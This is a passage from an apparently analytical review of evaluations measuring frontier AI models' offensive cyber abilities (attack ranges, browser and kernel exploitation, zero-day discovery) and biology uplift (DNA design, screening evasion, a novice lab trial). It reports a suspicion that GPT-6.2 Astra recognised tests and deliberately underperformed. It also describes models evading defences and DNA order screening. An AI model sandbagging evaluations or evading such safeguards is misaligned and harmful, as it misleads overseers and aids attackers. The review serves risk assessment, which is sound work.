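In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai built ranges that do include some defences. They split an attack into two parts and tested them separately. For the first part, getting in, they collected 110 security flaws in 15 real web applications. Some were zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers), some were already public, and the researchers had added others. In the second part, a model starts with an entry point and has to spread through one of eight company-like networks, which have 156 internal machines in total.

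Unlike AISI's ranges, the whole set is public, so other researchers can repeat the tests. An automatic checker looks for evidence on the target systems that an attack worked, rather than relying on the model's own report. The networks limit which machines can reach one another and include machines with no exploitable flaw, which makes it harder to find the right target by scanning everything.

Some of the networks have defences, which may include honeypots or software that blocks malicious programs. Honeypots are decoy systems that legitimate users have no reason to touch, so contact with one is a sign of an intruder. The design also allows for an operator who monitors the network and reacts to suspicious behaviour.

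Liu and colleagues tested six AI systems, giving each the same prompts and the same limit on the number of actions. The best, GPT-5.5 working through OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks inside networks. With more concrete hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%.

At the lowest hint level, a model gets only the address of the web application or the network's entry point. Higher levels add information such as which web pages have flaws, how the network is laid out and which known flaws to use. Hints roughly doubled the success rate on the web tasks, so a good part of the difficulty there was finding what to attack. They raised the success rate on the network tasks by about half. But even with hints, GPT-5.5 failed more than half of the network tasks, so finding what to attack wasn't the only obstacle there.

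The scores are averages over three independent runs, and the team also plotted the best and worst of the three at each limit on actions. The team lists instability between runs among the systems' main weaknesses. If someone ran the test again, a system that averaged 31.7% would probably solve a partly different set of tasks.

The systems also found flaws that the researchers had not included in the benchmark, including a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular AI program. When they worked under defensive pressure, they left warning signals and triggered honeypots. At other times they changed their attack code enough to get past the protections on a machine. So the models could evade some automatic defences, but they did not consistently avoid raising alerts. This matters for Zero Energy, where the Astra models got through despite automated protection, but nobody checked whether a human watching the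 alerts would have caught them.

AgentCyberRange can't settle that question for the Astra models. GPT-5.5, released in April, could finish The Last Ones only some of the time, while GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The newer models might be quieter, or they might be just as noisy but better at finding a route. Running them on the networks with honeypots would be a fairly direct way to find out.

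### AI attackers against AI defenders

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested an AI attacker against a live AI defender. The researchers, most of them at the security company Alias Robotics, mainly wanted to know whether AI could imitate well-known hacking groups closely enough to confuse investigators. In each experiment, they told the attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, to behave like one of five groups linked to Russia, China or North Korea. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or a smaller model made by Alias Robotics. Each attacker profile faced each defender on two simulated networks, one enterprise and one military, for a total of 20 experiments.

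The defender had a 30-minute head start, which it could use to change passwords, tighten firewalls and check how services were set up. It then watched logs and alerts, and when it detected an intrusion it could block addresses, lock accounts or isolate services. Each experiment lasted about six hours, including the head start.

The researchers counted an experiment as a compromise if the attacker gained control of a whole Windows domain or spread to at least three machines. They counted it as defended if the attacker got no further than one machine. All 10 experiments on the enterprise network ended in compromise, with 2 to 12 machines lost, while all 10 on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. Neither the attacker's profile nor the choice of defender changed this pattern.

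On the enterprise network, an AI defender with time to prepare could not contain an AI attacker, even when both used the same model. In 8 of the 10 experiments, the attacker took over the security software that the defender used to manage the company's computers and issued its own commands through it. The hacking-group profiles contained no instruction to do this. Adding a security product to a range therefore doesn't necessarily make the range harder, because an attacker who takes over software that can control every machine can use it too.

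The attacker in the new experiments might have failed on the military network even with no defender, so the results there can't be credited to the defenders. It had only about five and a half hours. In an earlier study involving some of the same researchers, an unopposed AI attacker needed about 4 hours to take over an enterprise range completely and about 48 cumulative hours for a military one.

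Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would have made no difference, because the attackers had run out of workable routes and were repeating the same scans well before the end. That is evidence that the attackers were stuck, but not that the defender had stopped them. The comparison with the earlier study isn't exact either, since a complete takeover is harder than spreading to three machines. Runs on the same networks without a defender would show whether the defender made the difference, but the researchers deliberately left them out of this study. Their earlier work included such runs and found that AI defenders reduced attackers' success by 0 to 55%.

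The experiments also varied less than a reader might expect from the number 20, because they used only one attacking model and two networks. The whole difference in outcome came from the network. A third network might have produced the same result as either of these, or a mixture.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if it took the machines before the defender contained it, even if it set off every alarm. They recorded separately how long detection took and which behaviour gave the attacker away. On the enterprise network, the decisive moment came within the first two or three hours, which left the defender little time to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours and its median run more than fifteen, so a defender who was reading the alerts there would have had longer to act.

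## Finding and exploiting flaws in real software

Other evaluations give the model software that people actually use, such as a web browser or a database, instead of a simulated network. They ask the model to exploit a mistake in the code, and in some of them it has to find the mistake first.

Success on real software is more direct evidence about the outside world than success on a simulated network, because a flaw in the current version of a browser exists on every computer that runs that version. Such a flaw can also let an attacker into a network from outside, a stage that Zero Energy barely tested. But evaluations on real software cover little of what an attacker does next, such as finding valuable data on the victim's network.

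### From a flaw to control

In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues define exploitation as turning a flaw into a concrete effect, such as reading files or running code without permission. Modern software has several layers of protection, so an attacker often needs an exploit chain, which uses several flaws in sequence to gain control that no single flaw would give. For example, a browser runs web pages inside a sandbox, which separates them from the rest of the computer. An attacker might use one flaw to take control of a page, but would need another to get out of the sandbox.

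*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divided the work of exploiting a flaw into five stages and tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript code in Chrome, Edge and many other programs. V8 has its own inner barrier around the memory that a page's code can use, in addition to the browser's sandbox. Each model had three runs per flaw. The table shows the number of flaws for which at least one run reached each stage.

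| What the attacker has achieved | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the faulty code run | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Made the software misbehave, for example by crashing | 24 | 27 | 37 |
| Gained some control inside V8's inner barrier | 12 | 13 | 35 |
| Reached memory outside that barrier | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Run code of their own choosing | 0 | 0 | 18 |

The first stage is easy because each model receives the patch that fixed the flaw, which shows where the faulty code is. The later stages separate the models much better. Only Mythos Preview could take over the engine, apart from a single success by GPT-5.5 using OpenAI's own coding tool. The two models would look fairly close if a crash counted as success, as it did in several earlier benchmarks, with GPT-5.5 scoring 27 and Mythos Preview 37. *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, a paper from November, uses the same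 stages and separately reports how many runs get past the inner barrier, because several public models had stalled there.

Lee and Brumley think the weaker models stalled because of weak reasoning, since many runs got stuck with plenty of their 300 turns left. Their explanation is plausible, and Mythos Preview's results at least show that 300 turns can be enough.

Even the last stage falls short of a usable attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, compare it to taking control of one browser tab. The attacker would still have to escape the browser's sandbox. Lee and Brumley also left out two things a real attacker would need: making the exploit do useful work without setting off security software, and making it reliable on machines whose exact software version is unknown.

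### Known flaws and contamination

ExploitBench came out in May 2026 and was saturated by September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%, according to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

As on its cyber ranges, OpenAI gave full credit if any run succeeded. Astra had five runs at each flaw, and a run succeeded if the model ended up running its own code. A perfect score therefore doesn't mean that Astra succeeded every time. The benchmark's standard procedure involves no human help during a run, but people had already done much of the work by finding the flaws and writing the patches that the model received.

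The flaws are also public, so the test may be contaminated. This means the model's training data may have included the answers or closely related material, letting it pass partly from memory. OpenAI thinks this may have inflated Astra's score. It cites one task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw in V8 and used that to take over the engine.

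Publicly known exploits for that flaw worked only some of the time, but Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview, given the same task, built one that nearly always worked. Its technique had never been published, though Lee had privately discussed the same plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. The other model also took over the engine, but it used a flaw it remembered.

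Lee and Brumley tried to keep memorised answers from earning credit. Their grader changes the memory layout and secret values between rounds, and a model must succeed in all three. In their tests, 429 submissions contained fixed memory addresses, and none of them earned credit for it. They don't claim to have ruled out memorisation, but they mostly saw models reusing general techniques, as a human expert would. Astra's substitution shows that changing the secret values stops a model from copying an old answer, but not from using its knowledge of another flaw in the same software.

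How much this matters depends on the threat. Many organisations are slow to install updates, so a model that remembers old flaws and can exploit them would be useful to a criminal. But this ability is poor evidence that a model can break into fully updated software.

ExploitGym, a larger test of known flaws, is not saturated. OpenAI's version has 869 challenges involving V8, the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system) and many smaller programs. Astra solved 42.4% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%. The test gives no credit for partial progress, and an AI judge has to confirm that the model used the intended flaw. In an earlier test, Mythos Preview completed 226 challenges but used the intended flaw in only 157 of them.

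### Flaws newer than the training data

Testers can avoid contamination by keeping a test private, as Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes for the company's short challenges, or by using flaws that became public after the model's training data ends. OpenAI did the latter with an internal version of ExploitBench, which contains 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026.

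Astra scored 39.0% on this set, about seven times GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5%. OpenAI says in a footnote on the launch page that the 300-turn limit held Sol back, and that Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is a little over three times that higher figure.

It is tempting to treat the drop from 100% to 39% as the effect of contamination, but the two scores measure different things. The new set also requires attacks on official Chrome releases, and OpenAI warns that some of the flaws may not allow a takeover at all. The scoring probably differs too. Since 39% of 20 is 7.8, the score can't be a simple count of flaws solved, and is presumably an average over repeated runs. If Astra had a 39% chance on every run, the chance of at least one success in five runs would be

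$$1 - (1 - 0.39)^5 \approx 0.92$$

In practice, a model will solve some flaws nearly every time and others never, so pooling five runs would raise the score by less than this. Still, the scoring rule alone could explain a good part of the gap. Comparing Astra and Sol on the new flaws is more informative, because those flaws are unlikely to have been in either model's training data.

Astra also found and used two zero-days during this test, although its task was to exploit flaws that OpenAI had specified. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the zero-days formed part of an exploit chain and that the company was reporting them to the software's maintainers. Astra probably did not recall them from memory, since the maintainers did not know about them. They are better evidence than the 39% that Astra can discover flaws, but because the test was of something else, they don't show how often it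 could find such flaws if asked. People chose the specified flaws and set up the test, but OpenAI reports no human involvement in finding the two zero-days.

A test built from recent flaws isn't necessarily difficult, however. Cheng and colleagues used 12 flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. All 12 came to light after the models' training data ended, and Mythos Preview exploited every one in simulation, with up to eight attempts at each. Such sets also go out of date quickly, because a later model's training data may describe the flaws. OpenAI would need a new set of 20 for each generation of models.

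### OpenAI's open-ended tests

An evaluator can also give the model only a target and a goal, and leave it to find the flaws itself. OpenAI's experts did this with a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. Astra had the source code, working copies of the software, standard research tools and web access, and could use up to 64 helper agents.

In the browser test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and after 29 hours had built an exploit chain that ran code outside the sandbox. The experts then discovered that the copy they had provided lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. According to OpenAI, the finished attack could run commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page.

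In the other test, Astra started with an ordinary user's access to a hardened version of the operating system and gained full control within 12 hours. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the model combined several flaws into a chain, but the company's system card, published two days later, says it found several and used one. Astra gained full control either way, but it is uncertain whether it used an exploit chain in the strict sense.

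The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI's rules barred them from giving Astra ideas or influencing the direction of its research. Astra therefore got much less help than usual, since a human researcher working with AI normally points it at promising code and stops it from following dead ends. Astra did the technical work by itself, but people still chose the targets, and the experts set the second task after realising that the first browser was too weak.

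These results are the most impressive in the system card and the hardest to generalise from. OpenAI says its experts supervised "several" evaluations of this kind but describes only two, so the success rate is unknown. It also withheld the products' names and exact settings because some users may not have installed a fix yet. That is sensible, but it means outsiders can't check how strong the protections were.

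### FrontierCyber

Irregular has tried to make open-ended search repeatable. In December 2025 it reported that its evaluations had started to find real flaws, including three zero-days, although that had not been the aim. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that such finds are not enough because they depend on the choice of software, the timing, the tools and luck, and because a flaw can't be reused to test discovery once it is public.

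FrontierCyber, the company's benchmark, uses real phones, routers, databases and other software, with no planted flaws. Each challenge sets the system, the goal and the model's starting position, but lets the model choose its method. For example, a model might control an app with no special permissions and have to copy a file from the phone's Downloads folder. To prove it succeeded, the model must recover a hidden piece of text that it can reach only by achieving the goal. Some challenges, which Irregular labels separately, use older software with known flaws, so solving a challenge doesn't always mean finding a new flaw.

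Because nobody knows the solution to a challenge beforehand, Irregular has to predict how hard it is from factors such as how closely experts have already examined the code, how strong the protections are and how many steps an attack is likely to need. It sorts the challenges into four bands (Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite) and later compares its predictions with the models' results.

Irregular also places markers in the systems to detect partial progress. For example, a phone's browser has no legitimate way to find out which other apps are on the phone. Irregular installs an app with a distinctive name, and if that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably obtained information that the browser should have kept from it. Because of these markers, a failed attempt is more informative than one on Zero Energy.

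Challenges based on real software can get easier as the software and public knowledge of it change. For example, a flaw that was unknown in June may have a published fix by September. Irregular therefore saves a dated snapshot of the whole benchmark, and compares models only if they ran on the same snapshot at the same time. This makes comparisons between models fairer but long trends harder to measure. AISI could compare models released 18 months apart on The Last Ones because its network didn't change.

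Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38%, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

The predictions don't look very accurate below the Elite band. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The Elite challenges do seem harder. Astra failed all seven, which would happen only about 3% of the time if it had the same 39% chance on each as on the Hard ones and the results were independent. But seven challenges are too few to show that its real success rate on Elite challenges is close to zero.

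Astra's successes included several zero-days. One worked even on the latest release of a widely used database and let an attacker who could connect to the database run commands on its server. Another let an app on an up-to-date phone change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. A third gave Astra control of a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for that challenge. Irregular notes that a complete attack on a normally configured browser would also need a flaw to escape the sandbox.

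Irregular also gave Astra 22 short challenges that test separate skills, and Astra solved 20 of them at least once. Its average success rate was 100% both on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws. But it failed most of the challenges on real systems.

Astra averaged 52% on evasion, the skill of getting past defences without being caught, compared with Sol's 51%. Astra had improved at nearly everything else. With so few challenges, this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that gets better at breaking in also gets better at staying hidden. Neither Zero Energy nor OpenAI's tests of the browser and operating system measured evasion.

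### What counts as hardened

The system card includes Irregular's conclusion that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". It also reports that OpenAI's experts had seen Astra break into a browser and an operating system that OpenAI calls hardened.

The companies' accounts are factually consistent. Each company reports what happened in its own tests, and a model can succeed against one target and fail against another. Irregular saw no successful attack of this kind in its tests, but that doesn't show that Astra can't carry one out.

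Part of the difference probably comes from how the two companies use the word "hardened". Neither defines it exactly, but OpenAI seems to use it for widely used software with its normal protections in place, or with stricter settings for the operating system. Irregular's "fully hardened" appears to be a higher standard. Astra found ways to misuse an up-to-date phone and the latest release of a database, and Irregular evidently didn't count either as fully hardened. AISI used the word differently again, calling Zero Energy hardened despite having turned off some of Windows' protections.

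The wording doesn't explain everything, because OpenAI's final browser attack worked on an official release and escaped the sandbox, a step Irregular said was missing from its own browser case. A browser with all its usual protections should count as a hardened target. The amount of effort may explain more. OpenAI gave Astra web access, up to 64 helpers and, in the end, 41 hours on the browser, while Irregular ran its tests without public internet access and under limits fixed in advance for each challenge. The choice of targets could also matter, since some products are much harder to attack than others.

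Together, the two sets of results support the claim that Astra can break through the normal protections of at least one major browser and one operating system, given the source code, a lot of computing power and a day or two. Irregular's results give reason to doubt that it could do the same to most such targets, which matters because OpenAI's definition of its "Critical" rating refers to "many" hardened systems. Rerunning the seven Elite challenges with the resources OpenAI used would help show how much of the difference in results comes from those resources.

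## Biology: planning and design tasks, and the laboratory check

After a model attacks a copy of a company's network, the evaluator can delete the copy. Biology is harder to test because a complete test would produce a physical weapon.

Laboratory work is also slower than work on a cyber range, where the result of a command usually appears within seconds. Cells take days to grow, and an early mistake may not show until the end of the experiment. Laboratories also have to follow safety rules. Even a harmless trial with novices, described below, needed approval from an ethics board, safety training for everyone who took part, and authorisation to publish from a panel of biosecurity and national security experts.

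Evaluators rarely have enough time with a new model to run a laboratory trial lasting weeks. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). That was enough time for computer-based tests but not for such a trial.

Evaluators test single stages of the work or use harmless materials in place of dangerous ones. Most of their tasks end with a plan, a design or a computer program. Only a few studies check what happens in the laboratory.

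### ABC-Bench

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) introduces three tasks for AI agents, which are models that can run code and use other software. Most of the team work at SecureBio, and Anthropic and OpenAI have used the tasks in their system cards.

In Fragment Design, the model designs short pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join into a longer sequence. In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes a program that makes an inexpensive laboratory robot carry out a standard procedure for joining DNA. Screening Evasion tests whether a model can get a sequence past the checks that DNA sellers run on orders to catch dangerous sequences. The team published the instructions for the first two tasks but withheld those for Screening Evasion.

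A program marks the answers against fixed criteria and gives partial credit for each one the model meets. For the robot task, it checks whether the code runs in a simulator and whether the amounts, equipment and order of steps are correct. Each task has up to 10 variations. The team ran every model 10 times and left refused attempts out of the averages.

| | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
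|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 33% | 22% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 39% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 71%* | Refused 90% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70%* | Refused all | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100%* | Refused all | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | Refused all | 73% |
| Qwen3.5 | 76% | 57% | 57% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 44% | 73% |

*The model refused at least half of the attempts.

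The models scored highest on tasks where good instructions already exist. The robot's programming manual is public, and so are standard methods for designing DNA pieces. They scored lower on Screening Evasion, which has no published method. It is also the task most directly connected with misuse, so the highest scores are on the less worrying tasks.

Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median human expert on all three tasks. For Screening Evasion, this can only apply to the four models that mostly answered. The other four refused all or nearly all attempts, which is reassuring about their safeguards but doesn't show how well they could do the task.

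The human comparison is also weaker than it looks. The experts were biologists with a PhD or similar experience and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task, earned $200 for each one, and spent 175 hours in total. Their averages hide a wide split. On Fragment Design, Kimi K2.5's 75% placed it above 7 of the 12 experts, while Qwen3.5's 76% placed it above 11. So four experts must have scored about 75%. Even a perfect score did not place Claude Opus 4.6 above the remaining expert, who must have had full marks too. Those five people account for the group's entire average:

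$$\frac{4 \times 0.75 + 1 \times 1.00}{12} \approx 0.33$$

The other seven therefore scored zero or very close to it. So did the median expert, which means that beating the median expert on this task only required scoring above roughly zero. By similar arithmetic, 7 of the 13 experts on Screening Evasion earned almost no marks combined.

Most of these biologists probably had some idea how to design DNA pieces, but the task required them to write a program, whereas an expert would normally use a ready-made design tool or work by hand. The team found programming errors as well as biological ones, and acknowledges that the format may have held people back. However, the experts' instructions contained more hints than the models' did. The results are good evidence that models are better than many biologists at writing this kind of software in an afternoon, but weaker evidence that models know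 more biology.

### Joining the stages together

Liu and colleagues propose that evaluators build tasks that match successive steps on a pathway to harm, so that the combined results give an estimate for the whole pathway. In their example, evaluators would first test an AI system's ability to choose a biological agent, using questions and a marking guide. Separate tasks for AI agents would then cover obtaining a starting sample, ordering material and programming a robot to do the laboratory work. ABC-Bench already has versions of the last two.

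Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's three scores on ABC-Bench include partial credit, so their product, $0.94 \times 0.78 \times 1.00 \approx 0.73$, isn't the probability that the model completes all three steps. An average of 94% could mean that most designs were perfect, or that every design had a small flaw that made it useless. To estimate that probability, evaluators would need to know how often the model met every criterion at once.

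Even those figures wouldn't cover what happens between the stages, because the designers supply correct materials at the start of each task. In the robot task, the DNA pieces are already in place and the model is given the amount, however well it did on Fragment Design. In a real project, the DNA the model designed would have to arrive from the seller, and someone would have to check it and prepare it for the robot. An error that lowers the score only slightly at one stage could ruin the next.

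A failed stage matters less if someone notices it. Suppose a project has four stages and each succeeds 90% of the time. The chance that all four succeed is $0.9^4$, or about 66%. If the person can always tell when a stage has failed and can repeat it once, each stage succeeds 99% of the time and the whole project about 96% of the time. If they can't tell, they carry on with bad material and may not know where to start again. ABC-Bench's tasks don't measure the ability to catch mistakes between stages, so multiplying their scores could overestimate or underestimate the chance of completing a project.

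ABC-Bench also stops at joined DNA, which is far from a weapon. Liu and colleagues say that it leaves out steps on the pathway and that they are developing more tasks. Evaluators could test some of the transitions between tasks by giving the model its own output from one task as the starting point for the next, but they would still need a laboratory to test the transitions that involve physical work.

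### Long tasks in the developers' system cards

Anthropic's long virology tasks, like the short quizzes, now do little to distinguish the leading models. Claude Opus 4 had passed the 80% rule-in threshold on only one of the two tasks. By April 2026, the models in the Claude Mythos Preview system card scored between 79% and 100%, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of that part of the card.

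The same card covers a trial in which people had to produce a virology protocol. Scores ranged from 27% for the control group to 68% for Mythos Preview in an agentic set-up. Participants helped by Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those helped by Claude Opus 4.6. That is a clear improvement, but a protocol with four critical failures would presumably not work as written. The count of critical failures is the more useful result here, because a percentage score can rise a long way before anyone produces a complete plan that works.

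Because so many of its tests were saturated, Anthropic did not treat either result as decisive. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, explains that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. Anthropic now focuses on whether a model can replace or speed up expert researchers.

On one of Anthropic's computational design tasks, which involved predicting what a biological sequence does, Mythos Preview did better than 75% of a group of leading American specialists but did not consistently match the top 10%. The newest automated test of this sort that the outside reviewers knew of was an RNA design task from May 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Anthropic sends requests about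 virology and some other sensitive subjects to a different model, Opus 5.

OpenAI has relied more openly on questions. Its "High" rating means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The July 2025 *ChatGPT agent* system card reports that OpenAI applied this rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could give such help. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that their models could help novices in this way.

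The GPT-6 Astra system card, from September 2026, applied the rating again based on four question sets, alongside outside testing, red teaming and earlier laboratory studies. The thresholds come from human experts' performance.

| Question set | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
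| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI considers three of the four results above the threshold, although it thinks two of those sets may be saturated. It counts refusals as correct answers in case the model knew the answer but declined to give it. Whether Astra scores above the threshold on the hands-on questions depends on this adjustment.

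GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model released later to approved organisations, provides a rough check because it uses the same weights as Astra but refuses less. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it refused 9.4% of these questions, compared with Astra's 29.2%. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% before the adjustment and 85.0% after it, so Astra's 63.3% was probably well below its real ability and its 90.0% somewhat above it. The test has only 60 questions, so the difference between 85% and 90% is three questions.

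OpenAI's higher "Critical" rating is for a model that could help experts develop new kinds of threat, or complete the whole engineering process by itself. For this rating, the company uses four longer tasks in which the model studies data, runs analysis software and predicts the results of laboratory experiments. Three use unpublished results from experiments that outside scientists had already done. This is a clever way to check a model against physical reality without new laboratory work, and the model can't just remember the answers. But it only tests prediction, and a model could predict well and still be unable to plan or manage a project.

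Astra did not reach the threshold on any of the four tasks, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need the "Critical" rating. The thresholds are provisional. OpenAI says they are difficult to set, and it based those for the three new tasks partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI also wrote that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion that Astra should be rated "High".

The tasks in the card that most resemble whole pieces of scientific work came from SecureBio. In one, an agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. A version of Astra without refusals reached 83% of the original tools' performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* had earlier given Sol 82%. Comparing Astra's score with that earlier figure would suggest almost no progress, but Astra scored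 14 points higher than Sol on the same tasks. The cards don't explain why Sol's two figures differ, though the tasks or the version of the model could have been different.

SecureBio also ran a harder test of evading DNA screening, on which Astra scored 0.728 and Sol 0.726, effectively a tie. One of Astra's answers was the first SecureBio had seen get full marks on both criteria from the marking program, but SecureBio's experts, who have laboratory experience, doubted that the approach would be efficient or reliable. They had made a similar remark about Sol, after the program accepted its known but inconvenient way past one commercial screening system.

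SecureBio's experts also worked with Sol directly. They found that it gave meaningful help even to experts on sensitive tasks, but still needed human input because of weaknesses in its judgement. OpenAI reported SecureBio's agentic scores without setting a threshold for them, so the scores seem to have had a supporting role in its decision.

The same is true of a newer test that comes closer to a complete workflow. For OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the firm Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in simulation and then design a two-stage check of its own first findings. OpenAI calls the evaluation exploratory.

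Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that Sequitur found large improvements, while the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for "High". SecureBio found mixed changes and no distinct step up. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some tests and held back. The model may also have improved at managing long projects, which the question sets hardly measure. If so, a developer that based its rating only on those sets would miss the improvement. However, the workflow was simulated, so it could only go wrong in ways that its designers thought of.

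### Novices in a real laboratory

The best evidence about laboratory work comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a research organisation. In the trial, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks trying to complete five tasks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Luca Righetti, one of the senior authors, had earlier proposed a "gold standard" experiment of roughly this kind.

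The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI and the internet, and 76 to a group with only the internet. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before being assigned to a group. After that, there were 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

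The tasks were measuring small amounts of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

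The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%). This difference is far too small to show that AI had an effect.

Participants with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the figures were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference ($P = 0.025$). However, this was one of several comparisons, so the difference could still be due to chance. People with AI also completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner.

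Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, more people in the AI group than in the other group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so a few people who started well could raise the numbers at every later step. Using a statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps, the team estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped people progress, depending on the task.

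After seeing the results, the researchers also combined all five tasks in one analysis. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 therefore most likely gave a modest benefit, though they may have given none, and a large benefit is unlikely.

### What nine completions can show

Only nine people in the trial completed the central tasks. If three more people in the AI group had done so, its success rate would have gone from below the other group's to well above it. The 95% range for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the other group's is 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

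The researchers had expected many more successes. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. When a task is so hard that almost everyone fails with or without help, any benefit from the help is hard to see in the final score. Easier tasks would produce more completions but would be less like the work that worries people. Recording partial progress, as this trial did, partly avoids this tradeoff.

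The low success rates still indicate how hard the work is. Even at the top of the range, 2.62 times the internet group's rate, only about 17% of novices would succeed. That is somewhat reassuring about any one beginner working alone with a model from 2025, but less so if many people try or if they lose little by failing.

The trial was also easier than a real project in some ways. Participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, and some tasks, particularly assembling DNA, were simpler than usual. Participants also did not have to combine the tasks into one project. For the virus task, for example, the researchers supplied the DNA, so participants did not have to use what they had made. Even the central workflow was therefore a set of stages rather than an end-to-end task, by the definition used for the cyber ranges.

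Other features made the task harder. Participants had only eight weeks, could work only during the sessions, and could not study at home or ask anyone for advice. A determined person would have more time and could learn to use the models better. Stronger models have also come out since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Why a good plan may fail at the bench

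Novices with AI do much better when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared people with and without AI on several sets of biology problems. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, around three and a half times as high. The paper's own figure, 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds and slightly exaggerates the change. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), concluded from the two studies that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work.

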